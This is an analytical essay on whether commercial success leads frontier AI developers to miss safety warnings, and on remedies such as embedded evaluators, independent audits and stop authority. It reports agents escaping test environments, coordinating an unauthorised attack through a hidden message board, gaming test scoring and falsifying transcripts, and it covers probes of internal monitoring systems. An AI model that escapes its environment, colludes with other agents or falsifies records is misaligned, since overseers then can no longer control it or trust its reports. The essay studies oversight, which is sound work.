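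Anthropic acted on its own staff's warnings while it was growing extremely fast, so rapid growth doesn't always stop a company from doing so. However, this account comes from Anthropic itself, which published it when it needed to look careful. The work also served its business, because stronger security protects models that rivals would like to steal, and a model that learns to cheat is a worse product.

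The gaps in the effort fit premise 1 rather well. Anthropic wrote that it had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The three break-ins it reported in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, happened in tests of that kind. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false alarms.

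After the July incidents, Anthropic paused some tests and stopped using its riskier training environments on unreleased models for several weeks. In mid-August, it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) contrasts the later disclosure of these pauses with the August statement. The two are compatible, because Anthropic could pause some environments without pausing a model, but a reader of the August statement would have been unlikely to guess that parts of training had stopped.

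### What a safety grade measures

Commercial success doesn't seem to make AI developers careless. If it did, the richest ones should have the worst safety practices, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, found nearly the opposite. The table combines scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026), where 4.0 is an A.

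| Developer | July 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores rose slightly over a year in which their sales multiplied. But the two editions used different indicators, so a change of 0.02 or even 0.2 means little. OpenAI's grade was also C+ in the December 2025 edition.

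The grades mostly measure what companies write and publish. Seven experts judged 37 indicators using public policies, research, disclosures and a questionnaire. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the questionnaire. A rich company can more easily pay people to write policies and answer questionnaires. Mistral also objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models for others to adapt, since those users can add their own safety controls. The panel included several prominent critics of the industry, so the generally low marks partly reflect its high standards.

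OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in this index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026. In the last days of May, OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet during training or testing, but the information had not led to any useful action, and the panel couldn't have known about it. A high grade shows that a developer has tests, policies and people to receive warnings, while the claim about commercial success concerns what happens to a warning after they receive it.

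The low grades are more informative about whether developers notice risks. Reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A developer without one will write few internal warnings for its executives to ignore, so it could look better than OpenAI in news coverage while being in more danger.

### Weaker promises to pause

The same index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments.

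These were also the four highest-scoring companies. That doesn't show that success makes companies break promises, because only companies that have made promises can weaken them. According to the index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral still needed to publish a full safety framework.

Weakening a pledge also differs from missing a warning. Leaders discussed, approved and published the change, so they knew they were giving themselves more freedom to continue. They may have misjudged how dangerous the next model would be. The conditions about competitors suggest that rivalry motivated the change more than contentment with good sales did, though a company with more sales to lose would also care more about rivals.

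### What four explanations predict

Four explanations of the missed warnings are plausible, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Richer and poorer developers | One developer when its growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial success | Richer ones miss more warnings of equal seriousness | It listens more, unless poor results make it gamble |
| Competitive pressure | Wealth matters little, and those with the closest rivals miss most | It listens less, because it is falling behind |
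| Speed and novelty of the technology | Those with the most capable models miss most, rich or poor | Nothing changes until its models or tests do |
| Knowing acceptance of risk | Those that would bear least of the harm go ahead most often | It accepts more risk if delay now hurts more, and less if delay hurts less |

The explanations overlap. Knowing acceptance is a kind of decision, while the other three are reasons a company might make that decision or fail to make any decision. An executive could understand a danger and accept it because a rival was close. Success also attracts rivals and pays for the computing that makes models advance so quickly. Even perfect records might not show how much each explanation contributed.

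Internal messages would help show what staff believed. If success was the reason they missed warnings, they should have written remarks such as "this has worked so far". If the reason was competition, they should have mentioned rivals' launch dates, and if it was novelty, they should have expressed puzzlement. If they knowingly accepted the danger, the messages should contain an estimate of it and a decision to continue. The emails to OpenAI's executives are the only messages of this kind that outsiders have described in any detail, and the reported reply fits competition or acceptance at least as well as success.

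### Richer and poorer developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their models escaped test environments or got into outside systems. All four companies are rich, which fits the claim that commercial success led developers to miss warnings. They also have very capable models and large safety teams, so they are more likely to have such incidents and to detect them.

Looking harder could greatly increase the number of incidents a developer finds. Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 test runs, or roughly one in 47,000. If a poorer developer had the same rate but reviewed only 10,000 runs, it would find 0.2 incidents on average and have about an 81% chance of finding none. Many developers have probably never done such a review, so the lack of reported incidents from DeepSeek or Mistral is weak evidence that they missed nothing.

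Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic avoids some of these problems, since both have very capable models and staff who look for danger. Their growth rates imply that Anthropic took in about $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about $6.7 billion. Anthropic was also growing faster, yet that spring it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because of internal findings. OpenAI received warnings about its testing in the same months and carried on. If more success meant less attention to warnings, Anthropic should have been the one that carried on.

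This is only one pair of companies, and they differ in much besides revenue. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how to handle safety, so the two may have attracted different people. Anthropic also counts some sales more generously than OpenAI does, though the difference is probably too small to have put OpenAI ahead. The comparison is evidence against the idea that each extra dollar of revenue makes a developer less attentive. But both companies were successful by any ordinary standard, so it isn't evidence against the idea that every developer becomes less attentive past some level of success.

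Competitive pressure explains the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic a little better than commercial success does. OpenAI had been the leader and was being overtaken, so it had more reason to hurry. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition was so tense. But Anthropic also faced close rivals and took the time anyway, so pressure isn't a full explanation either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, thought OpenAI had an especially bad record but that others weren't much better.

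### OpenAI before and after its growth slowed

OpenAI's sales stopped growing around the end of September 2026. If commercial success was the reason the company missed warnings, its internal critics should have gained influence after that, whereas if competition was the reason, they should have lost influence.

The timing doesn't favour either prediction. OpenAI's most cautious steps, including the pause in August and the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, came before the flat period or just as it began. During the flat period it released GPT-6.2, and on 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards from training to release. A company that was growing well and had just been publicly embarrassed might have done the same.

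Caution may also reduce commercial success. Models earn most of their money soon after release, so a company that slows one model and cancels another will probably sell less. OpenAI's caution may have helped to flatten its revenue. Anyone who only compared its sales with its safety decisions could wrongly conclude that flat revenue had made the company cautious.

The Hugging Face incident makes the comparison even harder, because it gave OpenAI's leaders a vivid reason to listen to warnings just before growth slowed. A clean test would need a developer whose sales flattened without a scandal or a delayed model. Another would compare two similar warnings inside OpenAI, one from the spring and one from November, using records of how far up the company each went and how long it took to get an answer.

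The novelty of the technology helps explain why OpenAI missed problems even when its leaders were alarmed. In September, a model got past the company's safeguards, although OpenAI had spent heavily on them and had every reason to pay attention. A later review found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected. The technology was developing faster than the company's ability to monitor it, which explains these failures more easily than contentment or hurry does.

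Each stage of the Hugging Face case seems to have a different best explanation. The agents' particular way out was hard to foresee because it was new. The May findings got lost between teams, which can happen in any large organisation, though fast growth may make it more likely. Nobody had told the leaders of the July response about the danger, so they can't have knowingly accepted it. The executives who answered the emails may have knowingly accepted a danger because of release dates. The strict form of premise 5, "and not for others", is therefore wrong about this case. The modest form, in which success made some of the misses more likely, fits the executives' reply and the strain of rapid growth, but nothing yet rules out that a poorer OpenAI with the same rivals would have done the same.

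### Whether policies follow findings or rivals

Barkett and colleagues propose a test based on the safety policies that developers publish and revise every year or so. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its danger thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, the language should become more permissive, and clauses about rivals should become more entrenched.

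1. Collect every version of a developer's policy and list each change.
2. Ask people who don't know the dates to mark each change as stricter, looser or neutral.
3. List safety findings and competitors' moves separately, with their dates.
4. Check which kind of event tends to come before stricter changes and which before looser ones.

The second version of OpenAI's main policy on catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, having previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". OpenAI's own wording was more guarded. As quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It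 said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

By Barkett's test this looks mostly like drift, because the new clause was looser and mentioned rivals. But the clause dealt with what competitors might do in the future, so it fits the prediction about content better than the one about timing. The same revision also showed some learning. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised it for covering the risk that a model misbehaves while the company is using it internally, and OpenAI had an incident of roughly that kind fifteen months later. The commentary also criticised the revision for saying little about how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

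In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again, and it introduced stricter monitoring. It gave safety reasons for the rewrite, citing Astra's possible critical abilities and the Hugging Face break-in. The company seems to have learned from these warnings. The Astra finding is the better evidence of this, because it came from OpenAI's own assessment of a model that hadn't caused the break-in. The escapes are weaker evidence, because staff had known about some of them since May and the rewrite came only after the public found out. Dating the escapes from OpenAI's disclosure in July would make the company's response look faster than dating them from May. Only the text of the rewritten framework can show whether it is stricter overall, and the clause about rivals would be a good one to check.

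Two revisions are far too few to reveal a pattern. The industry also moves too fast for timing alone to show what prompted a revision. If rivals make an important move every three weeks and a safety finding appears every two, any revision will come within three weeks of both. Researchers would need to look for changes that address a specific event, such as a new rule on test environments after an escape, and would learn more from quieter years. Barkett and colleagues also suggest adding the accounts of researchers who have left AI developers to the same timeline, because those accounts may describe decisions that never reached a policy.

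Even a long series of policy revisions would show only whether a developer was learning or drifting, not why it drifted. A policy that loosened because the company was doing well would look the same as one that loosened because the company feared a rival. To test whether commercial success was the cause, a researcher would have to add each developer's quarterly growth to the timeline and see whether policies loosen most when sales are rising and there is little pressure from rivals.

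## External red teams and other structural remedies

A company can fix the step where warnings get lost without first determining whether success, rivalry or haste caused the failure. OpenAI's findings from May 2026 never reached the leaders who needed them in July. A rule that every escape from a test environment be reported to the head of security would have helped, whatever the cause. The cause matters later, when following the rule becomes burdensome and someone asks for an exception.

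### A remedy for each stage

| Stage | Remedy | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | External red teams, incident reporting | People find faults that staff weren't looking for | The report goes only to the team whose work is at fault |
| Interpreting | Outside review of the evidence | Someone with nothing riding on the launch judges what the results mean | The reviewer sees only what the developer supplies |
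| Escalating | Protected dissent, direct access to the board | A worried employee can go round a manager | Employees still fear for their jobs or shares |
| Acting | Stop authority, limits fixed in advance | A named person can halt work, under a rule written before the launch was at stake | Leaders overrule the person or loosen the limit |

An external red team is a group from outside a company that tries to find faults in its systems or safeguards before others do. By itself, a red team fixes only a failure to notice problems. If OpenAI had hired one in June 2026 and learned from it that agents could reach the internet, the team would have been reporting something OpenAI's own staff had already seen.

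Suppose a developer notices 40% of serious dangers, and 70% of warnings survive each of the three later stages. Warnings about only about 14% of serious dangers would then survive all three, down from the 40% it first noticed.

| Change | Share of dangers the developer acts on |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 0.7³ = 14% |
| A red team raises noticing to 90% | 0.9 × 0.7³ = 31% |
| Other remedies raise each later stage to 90% | 0.4 × 0.9³ = 29% |
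| Both | 0.9 × 0.9³ = 66% |

Even a perfect red team could not get this developer above 34%. The figures are invented, and real stages affect one another. Extra findings can crowd a committee's agenda, which would lower the later percentages. A team that is free to publish can raise them, because leaders know outsiders will ask what they did. How many stages an outside warning gets through therefore depends on the team's contract as well as its skill. A correct outside report can also stall at the interpreting stage, as OpenAI showed when it at first disputed the methods of researchers who had found a way into its systems in July.

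Incident reporting can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, so they have little reason to hide a near miss. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Three of the four kinds it lists involve harm that has already happened, so most near misses would fall outside the requirement.

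### Four kinds of outside assessment

Companies use the words "red teaming", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. The table gives the usual differences.

| Type | Access | Scope | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | The product or one internal system | Whether an attacker can defeat particular safeguards | Mainly the team responsible for them |
| Model evaluation | A model, usually over the internet and shortly before release | What the model can do or tends to do | The developer, often with a public summary |
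| Audit | Private documents, systems and staff | Whether the company's claims are true and its practices meet a standard | Directors and executives, sometimes regulators, with a shorter public version |
| Embedded assessment | Systems, staff and documents, much as an employee has | How the company's internal systems and practices work in daily use | The developer, and the public as far as the contract allows |

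The categories overlap. An embedded evaluator may spend the whole visit red-teaming, and an auditor may use the results of a model evaluation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two levels are feasible yet.

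OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about safety or add evidence for them. An assessor who starts from a company's claims may never look at a danger the company has made no claims about. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, so outsiders had no result to check.

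Pre-release evaluations also do not cover models that a developer never plans to release. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, according to METR's list of updates. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and other models the security tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI never meant to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the incident. Apollo was preparing to offer embedded assessments and so had an interest in this conclusion, but the dates support it.

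Outside review of evidence addresses interpretation more directly than red teaming does, because the reviewer may run no tests. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, and interviews with key employees. METR later reviewed a section on the risks of automated AI research, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's staff had drawn a firmer conclusion from the same evidence.

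A reviewer of this kind might have helped OpenAI before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but only by asking what the tests and user trials could not detect, even though their results were good.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 a METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

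Rein found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR (2026) reported on the exercise. None of the vulnerabilities seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's latest sabotage report. Charnock and colleagues add that Anthropic fixed one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it, and that another flaw would have been very hard to guess without knowing how the company's systems fitted together. An evaluator testing a copy of the model from outside would probably have missed that flaw.

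The pilot had one evaluator and covered only some of the monitoring. It does not seem to have examined the security evaluations in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. METR's report also describes no formal way to escalate a finding if Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic did act, so the pilot didn't show what would have happened after a refusal.

The second pilot followed the Hugging Face incident. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, first so that it could answer questions about its data and then so that it could give them fuller records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700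 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, and many had tasks they could not complete honestly.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked. A company that relies on such records to notice misbehaviour would need to protect them from its own agents.

Their work had several limits.

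- The investigators could not question the main model or search OpenAI's infrastructure directly.
- They had over a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.
- Apart from the general scope and terms of the work, OpenAI could remove any private information from the public report. METR wrote that, except where the report noted it, the company had removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.
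- OpenAI set the scope at 26 June to 13 July. That is wider than the dates Fortune reported, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

The scope also left out earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problems. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents had cooperated, but not why the findings from May had not reached OpenAI's leaders. An outside team can be allowed to examine a company's models in great detail but not the company's decisions.

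METR and Redwood staff later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, much as Rein had done at Anthropic. In October they reported finding several new vulnerabilities.

### Employee-like access, promised and delivered

On 12 September 2026, in an essay about slowing the pace of AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators would get desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the evaluators' reports, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised employee-like access too.

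Within a week, outside experts responded with a letter setting conditions, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is an odd choice by that standard, because in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help clients use Claude.

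OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the plan.
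- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor training and correct problems. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work, but agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge. OpenAI is giving the assessors "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, chosen to suit each assessment. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

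OpenAI's rules bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also makes lost warnings harder to report, because employees' knowledge is often the only evidence of them. If an engineer had told Apollo that nobody passed on the findings from May, Apollo would have had to find the paperwork or ask OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact before publishing this.

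Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. Working at the company's offices helps an evaluator only if they can run tests there and report the results.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Evaluators who depend on a company may learn to please it. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system on 233 plants picked at random from a group of 473.

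1. The researchers, and not the plants, decided which auditor went where, and they did so at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements without telling them beforehand.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had simply written down a number just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the worst polluters.

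The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from breaking the link between plant and auditor and how much from the repeat measurements. A developer might gain less if it let someone else choose its evaluator but nobody checked the evaluator's work.

Checking is also harder in AI because a model's safety is partly a matter of judgement, whereas the dust in a chimney can be measured. Two red teams can provide a rough check by attacking the same system without talking to each other. If one finds 10 faults, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. Together they have found 14, which leaves about 6. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults. Even so, a team that kept missing faults that others found would soon look careless or too friendly to the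 developer.

METR has dealt with part of the payment problem. It took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It still depends on developers to let it investigate. METR wrote in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

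Brundage and colleagues, including METR staff, had described the conditions for this in January. They wrote that developers usually grant private access through one-off contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. In terms of resource dependence, an evaluator needs access that only a handful of companies can supply and that each can refuse, while a company can choose another evaluator or none. Charitable funding can replace the fees that companies pay evaluators, but evaluators would still depend on the companies for access.

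They recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body to audit the auditors, like the one American law created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal. The Gujarat results suggest that this body or a regulator should also assign the auditor.

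External evaluators who work in a developer's offices may become too deferential to it. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what its supervisors had missed. Beim reported in 2009 that they deferred too much to the banks where they worked, and one person he interviewed had seen "capture" set in within three weeks. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who don't work at the developer review their findings. With rotation, each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems, so review by colleagues may be better while experienced evaluators are scarce.

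### Secrets, time and money

A developer may fear that evaluators will leak its methods or take them to a rival. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer than remote testing, because evaluators can use company laptops in supervised rooms and leave their notes behind. If evaluators had to wait long enough before joining a competitor, they might pose less risk in some respects than employees, who can often do so immediately. Evaluators also need good security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

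Secrecy can also become an excuse for removing awkward material. METR states whether a redaction mattered to its conclusions, which partly lets readers judge whether this has happened, even when they can't see what was removed.

The money involved is small for a large developer. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, less than OpenAI took in on an average day in the third quarter. Skilled people and time are harder to find. Developers' engineers have to prepare records, answer questions and explain systems, often when they are busiest. Charnock and colleagues still recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because developers change their models and safeguards so often that findings soon go out of date. With so few evaluators, that would probably mean fewer tests of finished models. The Hugging Face incident suggests the trade-off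 would be worthwhile for companies that run powerful models internally long before release.

Commercial success makes these remedies easier to afford but gives a company more to protect. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and the successful companies whose models they evaluate can offer them far more than a nonprofit can.

### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI could end most of these arrangements when the contracts run out. A company that answers questions voluntarily can also choose which ones to answer. After Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, US congressman Greg Casar asked for the logs and for the number of times in the past year that a model used internally had acted outside its permitted environment. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had released no logs, had not addressed his question about the number of incidents, and had not fully answered most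 of his other questions.

The safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits signatories to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. It allows exceptions, such as when a company has searched early and found nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, the law behind the Code, but can do so in another way. The relevant part of the Act has applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gives the European Commission the power to enforce it with fines from August 2026.

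The Code's duty concerns evaluations of models. It would bring in outside evaluators to help the company notice, and perhaps interpret, shifts in risk, but it doesn't place an evaluator inside the company to see how decisions are made.

Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues list among the regulatory requirements for outside evaluation, covers more of the organisation. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law.

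The word "retain" is a weakness because it leaves the developer to choose and presumably pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. An auditor might also confirm that a company had followed its framework without asking whether the framework was any good. An annual report is also slow for companies that replace their models every few months. Still, a legal duty has an advantage over a voluntary pilot, because a developer can't skip a year when it expects bad news.

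In a companion experiment in Gujarat, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled how often the state inspected some plants, but those plants complied only slightly better. The extra visits went to plants chosen at random and found fewer of the extreme polluters that the regulator was prepared to punish. More visits to an AI developer could likewise produce more reports without changing what it does. The honest audits worked partly because they went to a regulator that could order a plant to close.

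### Dissent inside the company

Employees see more than any outside reviewer, so a company may gain most by making it easier for them to disagree. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared three ways for small groups to work through a business problem. Some groups looked for consensus. In others, half the members proposed a plan and the other half criticized it, a method called devil's advocacy. In the rest, one half proposed a plan and the other half built a rival plan from opposite assumptions.

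Both methods that made groups argue led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were happier, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again. A company that chose its procedure by asking staff which meetings they liked would therefore probably choose consensus, the least effective method.

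However, colleagues know that a devil's advocate is acting. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people told to argue against a group with people who really disagreed. Real dissenters prompted their groups to think of more and better ideas than any of the role-players did. The two experiments are compatible, because staged disagreement can be better than none but worse than real disagreement. Both involved small groups whose members had no careers or shares at stake, so the size of the effects in a boardroom is unknown.

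Like devil's advocates, red teams have the job of finding faults, so executives may discount a long list of faults because the team would have produced one anyway. METR probably gained credibility by stating that none of the vulnerabilities it found at Anthropic seriously undermined the company's main claims. An engineer who built the system and now wants to delay it would be even more persuasive.

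Engineers who report dangers need protection. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical risks when they report a serious danger. It also requires developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with their directors at least quarterly. The law may not cover employees who worry about a danger outside their own job, and an anonymous reporter is easy to identify when only three people understand the system.

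Evaluators could give staff another way to raise concerns. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell a visitor things they haven't told management. But outsiders can also make people more guarded, or lead them to move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators can't see.

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about missing monitors had no one above those executives who would hear their case, so protection wouldn't have been enough.

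### Boards and the power to stop work

Charnock and colleagues propose that an evaluator with a serious finding first go to a named senior employee responsible for safety. If the answer was inadequate, the evaluator would go to the board or another oversight body, and in extreme cases to the government. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that owns no shares in the company but can choose some of its directors.

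Such a body may not use its powers, even when there is a route to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not. METR reviewed two sections of the report that autumn anyway.

A board can also have less power in practice than it has on paper. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Many of the employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The episode suggests that success can weaken a board by giving staff and investors a large stake in business continuing as usual. It doesn't show how the board would have handled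 a particular safety warning, because the board had not cited one. Directors might find it easier to delay one model than to remove a popular chief executive.

In some industries, an outsider has the power to stop work. American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is present, so the inspector can stop production by leaving. No outsider has comparable power over frontier AI development. Boeing's experience shows that even a regulator with such powers can delegate much of the checking to the company it regulates.

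At an AI developer, the person with the authority to stop work should be able to use it before everyone agrees. A better rule would have let any of OpenAI's on-call staff pause the test for a day after the alert on 27 June, even if their reason later proved wrong. This rule would lead to false alarms. But if a one-day pause costs $1 million and prevents a $200 million disaster one time in 100, 100 pauses would cost $100 million and save $200 million. If managers punished staff for the other 99 pauses, staff would soon stop pausing tests at all.

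Limits fixed in advance help because people judge evidence differently once a launch depends on it. Ziosi and colleagues write that in standard risk management, organisations set the criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses the risk. A developer might decide in January to stop a test if more than two agents in 1,000 try to leave their environment. If three do so in June, staff can argue about whether one of them counts, but they can't quietly raise the limit to five.

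Audia and colleagues recommended that successful firms set goals they have not yet met. An AI developer could set a numerical goal of this kind for safety, and people the company doesn't control should measure the result. Every quarter, an outside team could hide 100 harmful actions in the records of ordinary agents and count how many the company's monitors catch. If the target is 95 and the monitors catch 70, the company's leaders have a failure to explain, even after record quarterly sales. The team would have to change the actions each time, or staff would learn to catch those particular 100.

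A company can loosen or drop any limit it sets for itself, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did with their promises to pause. A developer could bind itself more firmly by committing to give six months' public notice before loosening a limit, while remaining free to tighten one at any time. Models go out of date so quickly that the model that prompted the change would lose much of its commercial value before the looser limit took effect.
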